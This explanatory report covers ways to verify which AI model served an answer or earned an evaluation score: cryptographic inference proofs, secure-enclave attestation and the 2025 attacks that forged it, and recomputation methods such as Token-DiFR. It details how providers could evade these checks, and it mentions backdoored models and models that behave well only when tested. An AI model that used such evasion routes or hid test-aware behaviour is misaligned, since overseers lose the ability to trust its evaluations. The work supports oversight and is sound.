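A FlashProve-Next proof establishes only that the share of bad computation, weighted by how much compute each step takes, is below one threshold, and that the share of tokens that break the sampling rule is below another. Both thresholds are 0.5 by default, so a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, in every answer and still pass.

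Song argues that the usual ways of saving money affect nearly all of the computation, so they far exceed the threshold. This is reasonable if the customer's main worry is being served a cheaper model. It is much less reassuring for safety, because replacing a few tokens can turn a refusal into instructions, and Song explicitly excludes such small changes from the guarantee.

The number of samples follows from the threshold. If at least half of the computation is bad, each random check has at most a one-in-two chance of missing it, so the probability that 105 checks all miss is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵. The probability has to be this small because a dishonest provider can keep hashing in private until it gets a favourable selection. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts over the lifetime of the service and wants the total chance of success to stay below 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. With 105 samples, that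 chance is at most 2⁶⁴ × 2⁻¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹, which is half of the allowance, whereas 104 samples would use all of it and leave no room for other weaknesses in the proof.

The system takes 105 samples from each of three pools, 315 in total. The pools cover the computation on the input, the computation that generates the answer, and the choice of tokens. If input and generation shared a pool, a provider could exploit long prompts. With a prompt of 10,000 tokens and an answer of 500, generation accounts for only about 5 per cent of the computation, so a cheaper model could write the entire answer without coming near the threshold.

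A stricter threshold of 0.1 needs 691 samples per pool and about 6.6 times as much proving work. Fewer samples are needed if the verifier supplies the randomness after the provider has committed to its records. Song then uses 51 per pool, allowing for 2³⁰ attempts with a total chance of success of about one in a million.

The guarantee also depends on how the system counts bad computation. In an early design, a provider could skip half of the layers, saving 38 per cent of the computing, while the system classed only about 0.01 per cent of the computation as bad. Song closed this gap by also looking at the operations that each sampled operation depends on, up to three stages back. By Song's estimate, a more elaborate trick could still avoid about 70 per cent of the work of reading a prompt while the system classed only about 4 per cent of the computation as bad. The guarantee does not cover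 this trick because preventing it would make proofs take much more computing. Song has not measured how badly the trick would damage the answers.

### Machine-checked mathematics and measured times

Errors in the mathematics could undermine all of this, so Song wrote much of it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The checked parts include the sample-size calculation and the argument that an honest provider's choice of tokens always passes. Song has not yet verified that the software matches the checked mathematics, and some properties of the commitment scheme remain assumptions. The full argument that the newest version reveals nothing about the weights is also unfinished. For FlashProve, Lean likewise covers the protocol but not the programs that carry it out.

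Song measured complete proofs on two models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family:

| Model | Version | Samples | Total proving time | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | First | 315 | 3,878 seconds | 150 MB | 12.0 seconds |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Newer | 153 | 570 seconds | 8.4 MB | 10.8 seconds |
| Qwen3-4B | Newer | 6 | 273 seconds | 8.4 MB | 7.2 seconds |

The newer version ran on a more powerful graphics processor, so better software explains only part of the improvement. The Qwen3-4B result shows that the system can handle a larger model, but six samples provide almost no security. Song also tested one component on a 30-billion-parameter model, but that test disclosed some of the weights and did not tie the proof to the answer the user received.

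The 570-second proof took about 103 times as long as generating the answer. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) calls the overhead of existing proof systems "prohibitive", and few providers would prove every answer at this overhead. Song suggests committing to every answer but proving a random 1 per cent, which would roughly double the provider's computation. If the provider could not predict which answers it would have to prove, the checks would soon reveal regular substitution of another model. Secure enclaves add much less overhead but require trust in the chip maker. Recomputing the answer also takes less computation than proving it, but the verifier needs the weights.

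### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof that a committed model produced an answer does not show that anyone evaluated that model. If the evaluator records the commitment for the weights it tested, customers who later receive proofs against the same commitment can tell that the tested weights are still in use. Participants at FAR.AI's workshop gave this application considerable attention, and *AViD Workshop 2026* describes it as technically tractable and commercially useful. A system such as FlashProve-Next can also cover the system prompt and sampling rule, but an outside filter would need its own proof.

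A commitment is much less useful if nobody has linked it to a tested model. Song cites work by Gong, Liu and Li (2026) showing that a provider can fill a nominally large model with weights that make most of its computation trivial. The provider can then truthfully prove that the committed weights produced the answer, even though the customer gets a much weaker model than its size suggests.

The proof also does not show whether the model is safe. A developer can produce valid proofs for a model that has a backdoor or that behaves well only when it detects a test.

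If the model uses tools, FlashProve-Next can show which results the model received, but not whether they were true. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weather website. Cryptography can establish that a report came from that site, but not that it is raining in New York. A lab can also provide a proof of origin for every answer from its public model while running a more dangerous model that it has never committed to.

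### Proving an evaluation score

The same methods could prove a test result. Liu, Xie and Zhang's zkCNN (2021) proved the accuracy of image-recognition networks as well as individual predictions, but work on language models has concentrated on proving single answers. To prove its 12 per cent score, the lab would commit to the weights, and the evaluator would commit to the questions and the scoring program. The lab would then prove that these weights produced each answer and that the program calculated the score from those answers. If the proof were zero-knowledge, the lab could publish the score without revealing the answers.

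At Solberg's rates, proving a 32-billion-parameter model's answers on a simple test, with 1,000 answers of 4,096 tokens each, would cost about $64 and take one graphics processor 26 hours. A realistic test of cyberattack skill would be much harder to prove, because the model may use tools over a very long session and the scoring may depend on whether an attack worked on another computer. Solberg's longest proof covered 16,384 tokens. At that length, attention already accounted for most of the work. Attention is the step in which the model relates each token to earlier ones.

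The lab could also run the test ten times with different random seeds and prove only the lowest score. To prevent this, the evaluator would have to fix the seed and the number of attempts in advance. Even then, the lab could rehearse in private if it had seen the questions.

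## Secure enclaves: how attestation works, what prototypes measured, what attacks showed

A secure enclave is a hardware-protected area of a chip or virtual machine that even the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter. Attestation from an enclave requires far less computation than a cryptographic proof, and well-configured models on recent AI chips run only a few per cent slower in an enclave. However, the verifier has to trust the chip maker and, as attacks published in 2025 showed, anyone who can physically reach the chips.

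### From power-on to a signed report

Data centres usually divide each server into several virtual machines. The program that does this, the hypervisor, can normally read everything in their memory, and the operator controls the hypervisor. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, describes two hardware features that prevent this. The processor can block other software from accessing part of the memory, and it can use a key that no software can read to encrypt data before sending it to the separate memory chips. The hypervisor can still see which parts of the memory a program uses and when.

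Early enclaves, such as Intel's SGX, protected a single program and had little memory. Newer ones, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine with its own operating system, which makes them far more practical for AI.

An enclave doesn't stop the program inside it from sending secrets out, so a verifier needs to know which program is running. While the protected machine starts up, the hardware keeps a running value in a register that software can extend but not overwrite. For each component it loads, it hashes the component, joins the result to the current value and hashes the two together:

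new value = H(old value, H(component))

The final value, called the measurement, depends on every component and on their order. In a toy version, the register starts at 0 and each component has a three-digit fingerprint. Each step multiplies the register by 7, adds the next component's fingerprint and keeps the last three digits.

| Component | Fingerprint | Register, safety filter on | Register, safety filter off |
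|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 412 | 412 | 412 |
| Operating system | 087 | 971 | 971 |
| Settings file | 230 (on) or 518 (off) | 027 | 315 |
| Model-serving program | 655 | 844 | 860 |

A verifier who expects 844 and receives 860 knows that something has changed, but not what. The toy rule is easy to cheat, because an operator who had turned the filter off could load an extra component with the fingerprint 824 to bring the register back to 844. A real hash such as SHA-256 rules this out in practice.

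The operator must also be unable to invent a measurement, so the manufacturer builds a unique secret key into each chip. The chip's key certifies an attestation key, which signs the report, and a chain of certificates links the attestation key to the manufacturer. Without the certificates, a verifier could not tell whose key had signed the report. The report must also contain the verifier's nonce so that the operator cannot reuse an old report.

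Once the report passes, the verifier can entrust secrets to the enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by a security company and an AI developer, sets out how a developer could deliver encrypted weights to a server it does not trust:

1. The program in the enclave creates a fresh pair of keys and puts the public one in its signed report.
2. The developer's key server checks the report and compares the measurement with the ones it accepts.
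3. If they match, the key server encrypts the key to the weights with the enclave's public key and sends it over.
4. Only the enclave has the matching private key, so only the enclave can unlock the weights.

The attestation report has to include the enclave's public key. Otherwise the operator could present a genuine enclave's report alongside the operator's own key. Customers can also use a public key included in the report to encrypt prompts so that only the enclave can read them.

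Large language models mostly run on graphics processors (GPUs), whose memory is outside the main processor's protection. NVIDIA's H100 and later chips can start in a confidential mode, each with its own secret key and measurement. The virtual machine sets up an encrypted channel to the GPU, and the verifier receives reports on both the virtual machine and the GPU. Intel's attestation service, for example, checks the Intel report itself and forwards the GPU evidence to a service run by NVIDIA. The verifier therefore has to trust both chip makers, and NVIDIA has published little about its design. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) reconstructed the system from scattered documents and experiments, because only one component, a driver module, was open source.

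### What the measurement can miss

If the toy machine does not measure its settings file, the register goes straight from 971 to 452 whether the safety filter is on or off. The signature is genuine and the hash matches, but the verifier cannot tell whether the filter is on.

Gloria Z thinks gaps like this may be the most likely way for attestation to fail, because they let an operator cheat without breaking any cryptography. The security firm Trail of Bits heavily emphasized them in its audit of WhatsApp's private AI system. A single unmeasured option that the operator sets when launching the program can be enough to defeat attestation.

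The measurement also describes the machine only as it started, so an attacker who later takes over its operating system could replace programs or edit settings without changing the measurement. Tinfoil, a company that sells private AI services, narrows this gap by including a configuration file in the launch measurement. A small program runs first, enforces the file's rules, collects reports from the GPUs and adds the outcome to the signed report.

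The enclave usually loads model weights after start-up, so its software has to hash them separately. If it hashes them before a later change, such as conversion to a smaller number format, the hash may not determine which model finally runs. A badly designed hashing scheme could give the same hash to two models that behave quite differently.

When someone finds a flaw in an enclave program, every key server has to stop accepting the flawed version's measurement. Otherwise, Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn, an attacker could run that version and receive the keys.

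Even a complete measurement does not show what a program does until someone connects it to source code that people can read. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that letting one party build the enclave program undermines the others' assurance. If the developer compiles it, customers cannot be sure that the compiled file lacks a hidden function for copying their prompts, even if the published source code is harmless.

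A reproducible build solves most of this problem. One party publishes the finished file, and the others compile the same source and check that the result is identical. Every stage has to be reproducible, from compiling the program to packaging the final image, because a single different timestamp would change the hash. Few projects achieve this. A common substitute is to have an outside build service such as GitHub Actions compile the program and sign the result, which adds that service to the trusted computing base.

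Reproducible builds can fail to reveal a backdoor added by the compiler, the program that turns source code into a file a computer can run. In a 1984 lecture, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described a compiler that adds a backdoor whenever it compiles the program that checks passwords. It also copies this behavior into any new version of itself that it compiles, so the source code of both programs looks clean. If every auditor uses the tampered compiler, their files will match and all of them will contain the backdoor.

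David A. Wheeler later developed a test for compiler tampering. The auditor compiles the suspect compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with and the build is reproducible, the final file should be identical to the one the suspect compiler produces when it compiles its own source. The test works unless someone has tampered with both compilers in the same way. Auditors have no equivalent test for the processor, because they cannot rebuild a chip from its source.

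### Whom a report convinces

A signed report is evidence only for people who know which measurement to expect and have a reason to accept it. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, a post that accompanied the 2025 design paper, described how the company might use attestation for its model Claude. Most of the serving software would run outside the protected area, where engineers could change it freely. A small program called the loader would run inside, decrypt weights and prompts, and pass them to the AI chips. It would accept only programs signed by Anthropic's build server, which makes sure that several engineers have reviewed the code. A key server would check the loader's report before releasing any keys.

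Anthropic says the decision about what counts as trusted "ultimately rests on the keyserver". This is a sensible way to protect weights and customer data from an intruder who has taken over a server or from a cloud company's staff. But if Anthropic runs the keyserver, signs the programs and picks the acceptable measurements, it can approve different software at any time, and the public would get no evidence about what Claude runs on.

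The protection against the cloud company would also be incomplete. Encrypted memory did not yet work well with AI chips, so Anthropic planned to rely on its computing suppliers for physical security and for the hypervisor. It called the design an early sketch and said it was exploring ways for outside parties to check the code and run their own key servers.

Gloria Z describes existing systems from Apple, Google, WhatsApp and Tinfoil in which the customer's software verifies the enclave's attestation report before opening an encrypted connection to the enclave. For the check to be meaningful, the companies also have to publish logs of their software versions or let outsiders inspect the code. An auditor could run the same check without reading anyone's messages.

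A cloud company that never had the weights cannot use them until an independent key server releases the key, but the lab that trained the model normally has an unencrypted copy and could run it on another machine without anyone's permission. To prevent this for especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention destroying the unencrypted copy after training or training the model inside an enclave. An attestation report on one virtual machine also does not cover a second, unmonitored one on the same server.

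NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists several threats that confidential computing does not protect against, including a malicious software image from the model provider, an application that records customers' data, and a compromised administrator of the key-release service. It says that companies can usually agree on signed files, measured builds and logging rules without reading each other's source code. That may be enough for two companies with a contract, but a regulator that suspects the model provider would need to read the source code or send someone to read it.

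### Running an audit inside an enclave

The design in *Attestable Audits* directly addresses the case of the lab and its 12 per cent. After both parties check the enclave's report, the evaluator sends the enclave the encrypted questions and test code, and the developer sends the encrypted weights. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, an inner compartment that isolates the model and test code, and releases a single overall score. It also publishes a signed report that ties the score to hashes of the weights, code and questions. Customers who later use the model in another enclave receive a signed report with each answer, linking that answer to the audited weights and their score.

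The researchers, from the University of Cambridge, built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro enclaves. They ran three common tests on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, with 500 prompts each:

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Score on general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 cores | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
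| No enclave, GPU | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave slowed the model by only about 10 per cent, but it required a larger rented machine, which roughly doubled the cost. Running the model without a GPU raised the cost much more. Based on the prices in *Attestable Audits*, running the model in the enclave cost about 48 times as much as running it on a GPU. The paper reports 21.7 times, but that figure is for ordinary processors outside an enclave.

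At these rates, a simple test with 1,000 answers of 4,096 tokens each would cost about $240 and take one machine nearly 26 days. Solberg's cryptographic proofs would cost only $64 and take 26 hours for a model four times the size. The researchers expected a version with GPUs to cost at most a few times as much as ordinary computing, and later measurements suggest it would cost even less than that.

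To fit the model into the enclave's memory, the team had to reduce its weights to 4 bits. Their design includes a signed report that the smaller version came from the original, which is supposed to make an audit of one a valid approximation for the other. But the report doesn't prove that the two versions would get the same score.

*PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to GPUs and to more stages of a model's life, including data preparation, training, fine-tuning, evaluation and chat. For each operation, the enclave hashes the inputs and outputs, then signs the hashes together with the operation's name. Verifiers can then link the signed reports, for instance to confirm that a customer's answer came from a model fine-tuned on a particular dataset.

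Large datasets were harder to handle. They stay on an ordinary disk, where the operator could alter a record after the enclave has hashed it but before training uses it. Hashing each record at the moment of use solves this, but training reads records in random order, so the usual chain of hashes would give a different result every time. Chantasantitam and colleagues instead turn each record into a number and multiply the numbers together, wrapping around at a large prime *q*:

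dataset hash = h(*b*₁) × h(*b*₂) × … × h(*b*ₙ) mod *q*

Records with the values 3, 5 and 7 multiply to 105 in any order. A check that used only this product would let the operator serve the records in a different order from the one the training program specified, which can affect the finished model. The system therefore hashes each record together with its position in the dataset.

The tests used Intel TDX with an NVIDIA H100. Compared with the same enclave without the extra measurements, fine-tuning took at most 2.3 per cent longer. A general-knowledge test took 1 to 2.5 per cent longer when the questions fitted in memory, and 8 to 11 per cent longer when they stayed on disk. A report on a single question to Llama-3.1-8B raised the time from 15 to 43 seconds, mostly because the system had to hash the 15-gigabyte model. In a chat session with 50 questions, the total rose only from 227 to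 256 seconds.

Chantasantitam and colleagues also formally checked their protocol's logic with a program called Tamarin. The result assumes that the hardware works as described. They excluded physical attacks and side channels, which leak secrets through things like timing.

### The cost on current chips

Those figures leave out the performance overhead of the enclave itself. Asad and Grunseid (2026), who both work at the company Confidential.ai, measured it in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They ran each workload with the protection on and off, on a server with eight NVIDIA B200 chips.

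| Workload | Speed lost |
|---|---|
| One GPU, software adapted for enclaves | under 1% |
| One GPU, standard software | 35–39% |
| 229-billion-parameter model on four GPUs | about 1.5% |
| The same model on eight GPUs | about 3% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

Calculations run almost as fast with the protection as without it. The slowdown comes from encrypting what passes between the chips. Sending one command to the GPU takes about 16 microseconds instead of 3.5, so software that sends many small commands slows down a lot. In an artificial test, the protection made the model take 2.41 times as long with commands sent individually, but only 1.04 times as long with commands bundled.

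Encrypting traffic between GPUs slows them down, and better software cannot eliminate this performance loss. The loss is largest for short answers, because the GPUs exchange a lot of data while they process the prompt. On eight GPUs, it fell from 14 per cent for answers of 256 tokens to about 1 per cent for answers of 2,048 tokens.

For a provider that configures its system well, the slowdown is therefore no longer a strong reason to refuse attestation. But Asad and Grunseid tested only one server, and did not measure how long attestation takes or examine whether the protection works. Models too large for one server could slow down more, because the confidential mode blocks the fast direct route between GPUs in different servers.

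### The attacks of 2025

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that broke enclaves with cheap equipment, though all three require physical access to the server. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, and Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, worked against Intel's SGX. Intel (2025) acknowledged that either could be used to attack the attestation keys, and that Battering RAM also let an attacker read and change protected memory. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) put the cost of the equipment at $50 to $1,000, and KU Leuven said its device cost less than 50 euros.

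The third attack, TEE.fail, worked against the newer systems that AI services use. According to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*, researchers from Purdue and Georgia Tech extracted keys from both Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP with equipment costing under $1,000. NVIDIA's confidential mode depends on those systems, so the stolen keys also undermined attestation for its GPUs. An attacker could run AI workloads with no protection while appearing to use an enclave.

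For oversight, a stolen attestation key is worse than stolen data. A lab that extracts the key from one of its own servers can run any model on any machine and sign a report containing the audited model's measurement. The verifier would see a fresh nonce, a valid signature, certificates that lead back to the chip maker and a matching hash. The chip maker could revoke the chip's certificate, but only if it learned of the theft.

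The chip makers replied that they had never promised to stop such attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the new research does not change the company's position that these physical attacks are out of scope, and AMD took the same view. Intel had already said it would not list WireTap and Battering RAM in the public catalogue of security flaws. It pointed to an extra protection in newer processors that helps against attacks like Battering RAM, but the TEE.fail attack affects those processors too. Intel also advised anyone relying on a platform to understand how well its owner protects it physically.

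AMD has made at least one exception. *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* offered updates for a different flaw that required physical access, while maintaining that the flaw lay outside AMD's threat model. Some serious attacks need no physical access. Tom's Hardware reported on a flaw in AMD's system that let a malicious cloud host read protected memory and forge attestation reports. That attack falls within AMD's threat model, which excludes physical attacks but treats the host as untrusted.

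Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objected that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". Whether that is fair depends on who might cheat. A hospital that rents computing from a large cloud company mainly fears hackers and careless administrators, few of whom could open a server unnoticed. When a regulator audits a developer that owns its data centres, the suspect is the developer, which controls the building and has unlimited time with the machines. The TEE.fail attack also requires control of the server's operating system, which an owner already has.

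Intel and AMD explicitly decline to promise protection against physical attacks, and this exclusion also matters for protecting weights from theft. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a report by the research organisation RAND that defines five levels of security for model weights. For the top two, which are meant for models with dangerous abilities, RAND calls for enclaves that protect against physical attacks.

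### Proposed remedies

One answer is to keep the machines away from anyone with a motive to attack them. The lab could run its audit, or its whole service, in a neutral company's data centre. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, argue that a cloud provider would lose far more in reputation and future business than it could gain by attacking its own servers. The argument is plausible when the customer is a small start-up, but much weaker when the developer and the cloud provider are the same company, as with Google, or when a government could pressure the provider.

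The verifier also needs evidence that the enclave is in the neutral data centre. Ordinary attestation shows which software a genuine chip is running but not where the chip is, so an operator could keep an attacked machine in an office and present valid reports from it. Rezabek and colleagues therefore add a second signed report, from a security component that the cloud provider certifies as its own and that also records what the server loads at start-up. Software inside the enclave matches the two records and links the reports, so the operator cannot combine reports from different machines. The researchers built this for Intel TDX on Google's cloud. AMD's enclaves did not yet record enough about software loaded after launch to support it.

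Google offers a simpler check. Every TDX report comes with an identifier unique to the processor. According to Flashbots, the research group where several of the *Proof of Cloud* researchers work, anyone can look up this identifier in a public registry to see whether the processor belongs to Google. A report signed with a key stolen from a machine outside Google would fail this check. Intel has announced a similar scheme for confirming who owns a platform.

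An alliance of companies is also building a registry that covers more than one operator, but it started small. In December 2025, one member, zkVerify (2025), wrote that a sixth machine would be added in the coming weeks.

All of these schemes make the cloud provider part of the trusted computing base. The forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes Microsoft's attestation service as a black box whose users trust Microsoft's signature and cannot check the hardware's attestation themselves. Proof of location would help a customer who distrusts an unknown company renting servers from Microsoft, but not one who distrusts Microsoft itself.

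Gloria Z considers the difficulty of auditing hardware the biggest problem with enclaves, because outsiders cannot inspect how manufacturers design chips, make them or handle their keys. Projects such as OpenTitan, Caliptra and Tropic Square partly address this problem by publishing designs for security components, some of which are used in commercial products, including Chromebook laptops. Experts can check a published design for flaws and backdoors, but they still can't easily tell whether the factory followed it. Publishing the design also doesn't stop an owner from attacking the finished chip.

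The manufacturer's control over keys would also remain a problem. Anyone who can certify a key as belonging to a genuine chip can produce valid reports for a chip that does not exist. One possible solution is to derive each chip's key from tiny random differences in its silicon, so that the manufacturer never has to create it. Another is to send auditors into the factory, but everyone else then has to trust the auditors.

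*Attestable Audits* suggests running the same audit on several manufacturers' hardware, so that each party can rely on the report it trusts most. But every additional enclave holds a copy of the weights and the audit questions, and a thief would need to break only the weakest enclave. If two rival governments each insisted on a chip they trusted, the lab would have to accept a greater risk of its model being stolen.

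## Experiments in reproducing evaluations and recomputing outputs

A verifier can avoid relying on the provider's hardware by redoing some of the provider's work on trusted equipment and comparing the results. The provider can keep using ordinary chips. But honest runs of the same model on the same input often give different answers, and somebody the verifier trusts must have the model's weights.

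### What has to stay the same

An auditor who wants to repeat the lab's test of cyberattack skill needs the whole serving configuration, because even small parts of it can matter. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues sent the same 2,000 prompts to five companies that host Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model, and compared the answers with what their own copy would have written. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older system prompt and an older chat template, which is the text that a service wraps around each message to mark who is speaking. These older versions probably explained much of the difference between the two companies' answers and those of the researchers' copy.

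The auditor also needs the test software, which sets what tools the model can use, how long it can work and how many attempts it gets at each task. If a model has a 12 per cent chance of solving each task in one attempt, and the attempts are independent, it will solve about 72 per cent of the tasks with ten attempts at each. The grading method can also change the score. If another language model grades the answers, the auditor needs that model's version, instructions and settings too.

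Even with all of this fixed, the score depends partly on chance. On a test of 100 tasks, a model with a 12 per cent chance of passing each will score at least four points above or below 12 in more than a quarter of runs. The auditor needs the random seeds to repeat the original run.

The most useful record is a full transcript of each task, with every prompt, answer, tool call and tool result. It lets the auditor regrade the answers without rerunning the model and see whether some attempts failed only because a tool crashed. When rerunning the model, the auditor can feed it the recorded tool results, so it doesn't matter if a website has changed since the test.

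With an open-weight model, anyone can regrade the transcripts, rerun the test and recompute the outputs. With a closed model, an outside auditor can regrade the transcripts but can rerun the test only through the lab's own service, and the lab may have changed the service or may recognise the auditor. Once the lab retires the model, the auditor cannot rerun the test at all. The lab could also have invented the transcripts, and an auditor without the weights cannot check them by recomputing the outputs.

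### Why identical runs differ

Computers store most of a model's numbers with only a few significant digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result back to 100, and the same happens when it adds another 0.4. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, shows that answers to the same prompt vary mainly because servers process many users' requests together in batches. The software splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes because this is faster, so one user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service. Many engineers had believed that answers varied because the parallel parts of a chip finish in an unpredictable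 order. The article shows that this is mostly wrong, since multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result every time.

The company asked Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. It set the temperature to zero, so the software always picked the most likely token (greedy decoding). The 1,000 runs produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight gave it as "New York City". The answers diverged further after that.

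The company then rewrote three basic operations so that they always add numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. With the new versions, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the new versions took 42 seconds to do work that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for serving language models, built on this work to make a faster version.

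Fixing the order of additions in software is not enough to make results match if the chips differ. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small multiplication that amounts to adding 65,504, 0.001, −65,504 and 0.001. The correct total is 0.002. NVIDIA's A100 chip gives 0.0020, but its L40S chip gives 0.

### Exact replay

If a provider removes all these sources of variation, a verifier can rerun a request and check that the answer is identical. *EigenAI* (Ribeiro Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial service built on this idea. Each request fixes the type of GPU, the driver version, the sampling rule, the random seed and a hash of the packaged software. In 10,000 runs on two servers with NVIDIA H100 chips, every hash of the prompt, logits and tokens matched. No hashes matched when one run used an H100 and the other an older A100. Faulty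 memory also caused mismatches until the team switched on error correction.

The provider signs a receipt for each answer, publishes an encrypted record and puts up a deposit. Anyone can challenge the answer for a limited time. After a challenge, a committee reruns the request inside secure enclaves, and the provider loses money if fewer than two thirds of the votes support its answer.

One honest rerun is enough to detect a false answer, but settling the dispute requires stronger assumptions. Ribeiro Alves and colleagues assume that honest people control at least two thirds of the committee's own deposits and that the enclaves are secure. The enclaves also protect customers' prompts, so an attacker who could forge attestation reports might be able to read those prompts.

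The deposit is supposed to make cheating unprofitable. If a false answer is worth *G* to the provider, the deposit is *S* and the chance of a challenge is π, cheating loses money on average when

(1 − π) × *G* < π × *S*

If a false answer is worth $1,000 and has a 1 per cent chance of being challenged, the deposit must be more than $99,000. This could work well for small automated trades. But if a lab could save a $1 billion product launch by falsifying a safety test, it would need to deposit more than $99 billion at the same challenge rate.

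EigenAI's verifiers need the same type of GPU as the provider. Hawkeye is meant to remove that requirement by reproducing a GPU's matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor. To build it, Badash and colleagues ran specially designed numbers through GPUs to work out the order in which they add, how many digits they keep and when they round. The simulator matched the GPUs' results in every test, across three generations of NVIDIA GPUs, three number formats and matrices up to 4,096 by 4,096.

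The provider doesn't have to change its GPU software, but the verifier must know which GPU it used. A full replay also requires a known order of operations in the software and exact versions of every operation other than matrix multiplication. An ordinary processor is much slower than a GPU, so a verifier would probably replay only a small sample. Unlike with approximate methods, a dishonest provider can't hide small changes within an allowance for rounding errors.

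### Two providers and a referee

A customer with little computing power can instead pay two providers to do the same job and investigate only if their results differ. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, designed a procedure for finding out which provider is wrong, and it works for both training and answering requests. For a training run, it has four steps:

1. Each provider saves its progress at regular intervals and sends hashes of these checkpoints to a referee, who can be the customer.
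2. The referee finds the first interval in which the hashes diverge. The providers rerun that interval with more frequent checkpoints, and repeat this until they have narrowed the dispute to a single training step.
3. They then compare hashes of every operation within that step.
4. The referee carries out the first disputed operation and sees which provider got it wrong.

The referee uses about a hundredth of the computing power needed to run the model. With 20 checkpoints at each stage, the providers repeat less than 6 per cent of the training, but the checkpoints for a model with 8 billion parameters take up a few hundred gigabytes.

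Honest providers' results must match exactly, so Arun and colleagues also wrote software that performs additions in the same order on different GPUs. The software made a small Llama model run about 60 per cent slower. Paying two providers also doubles the cost, but the total is still less than ten times the cost of running the job once.

If one provider is honest, the referee will accept its result. If both submit the same false result, there is no dispute to investigate, and if they submit different false results, the referee exposes one and accepts the other. The customer therefore needs providers that are unlikely to collude. For a closed model, the developer would also have to give the model's weights to a second company, which few developers would want to do.

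### Checking tokens with a shared seed

Many providers use a mixture of chips and change their software often, so their answers are unlikely to be exactly repeatable. Token-DiFR (Karvonen et al., November 2025) allows for small numerical differences by comparing the provider's answer with the verifier's calculations one token at a time.

The provider and verifier share the random seed and use a standard sampling method called Gumbel-Max. For each token, the software uses the seed to generate a random number from the Gumbel distribution, which is shaped like a lopsided bell. It adds this number to the token's logit and picks the token with the highest total. Over many seeds, this picks each token exactly as often as the model's probabilities require, but with a known seed, the choice is almost completely determined.

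In a small example with three possible tokens, the verifier's copy of the model gives logits of 2, 1 and 0. The provider secretly uses a quantized version with slightly different logits:

| Token | Random number from the seed | Verifier's logit | Verifier's total | Quantized model's logit | Quantized model's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| B | 1.1 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
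| C | −0.2 | 0.0 | −0.2 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

The verifier expects A, but the provider returns B. Token-DiFR measures how far the returned token falls short of the expected one, using only the verifier's totals:

score = (highest total) − (total of the returned token)

Here the score is 2.3 − 2.1 = 0.2. The score would have been 0 if the provider had returned A, or 2.5 if it had returned C. At temperature *T*, the software multiplies the random numbers by *T* before adding them. The verifier caps very large scores and averages the rest over many tokens.

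An honest provider will occasionally return B as well, if rounding errors reverse two nearly equal totals. The rest of the comparison remains valid because the verifier calculates the next logits from the provider's text up to each point. The verifier can also process the finished answer in one pass, which is often three to five times faster than generating it.

In most of the honest set-ups that Karvonen and colleagues tested, the provider and verifier agreed on more than 98 per cent of tokens. For Llama 3.1 8B, they agreed on about 99 per cent when the provider was honest, 92 per cent when it had reduced the weights to 4 bits, and 76 per cent when it used the wrong seed. For a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, agreement fell to about 97 per cent simply because the provider used a different type of chip.

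Token-DiFR detected 4-bit weights within 300 tokens, with an AUC above 0.999. This means that a random 300-token batch from the 4-bit model will score higher than a random honest batch more than 999 times in 1,000. Subtler changes took more tokens to detect. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, a more compact number format for the model's stored record of earlier text took about 3,000 tokens to reach an AUC of 0.998. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.1 could be detected within a few thousand tokens when the hardware matched, but when the verifier had to allow for several types of hardware, the AUC was only 0.77 after 10,000 tokens.

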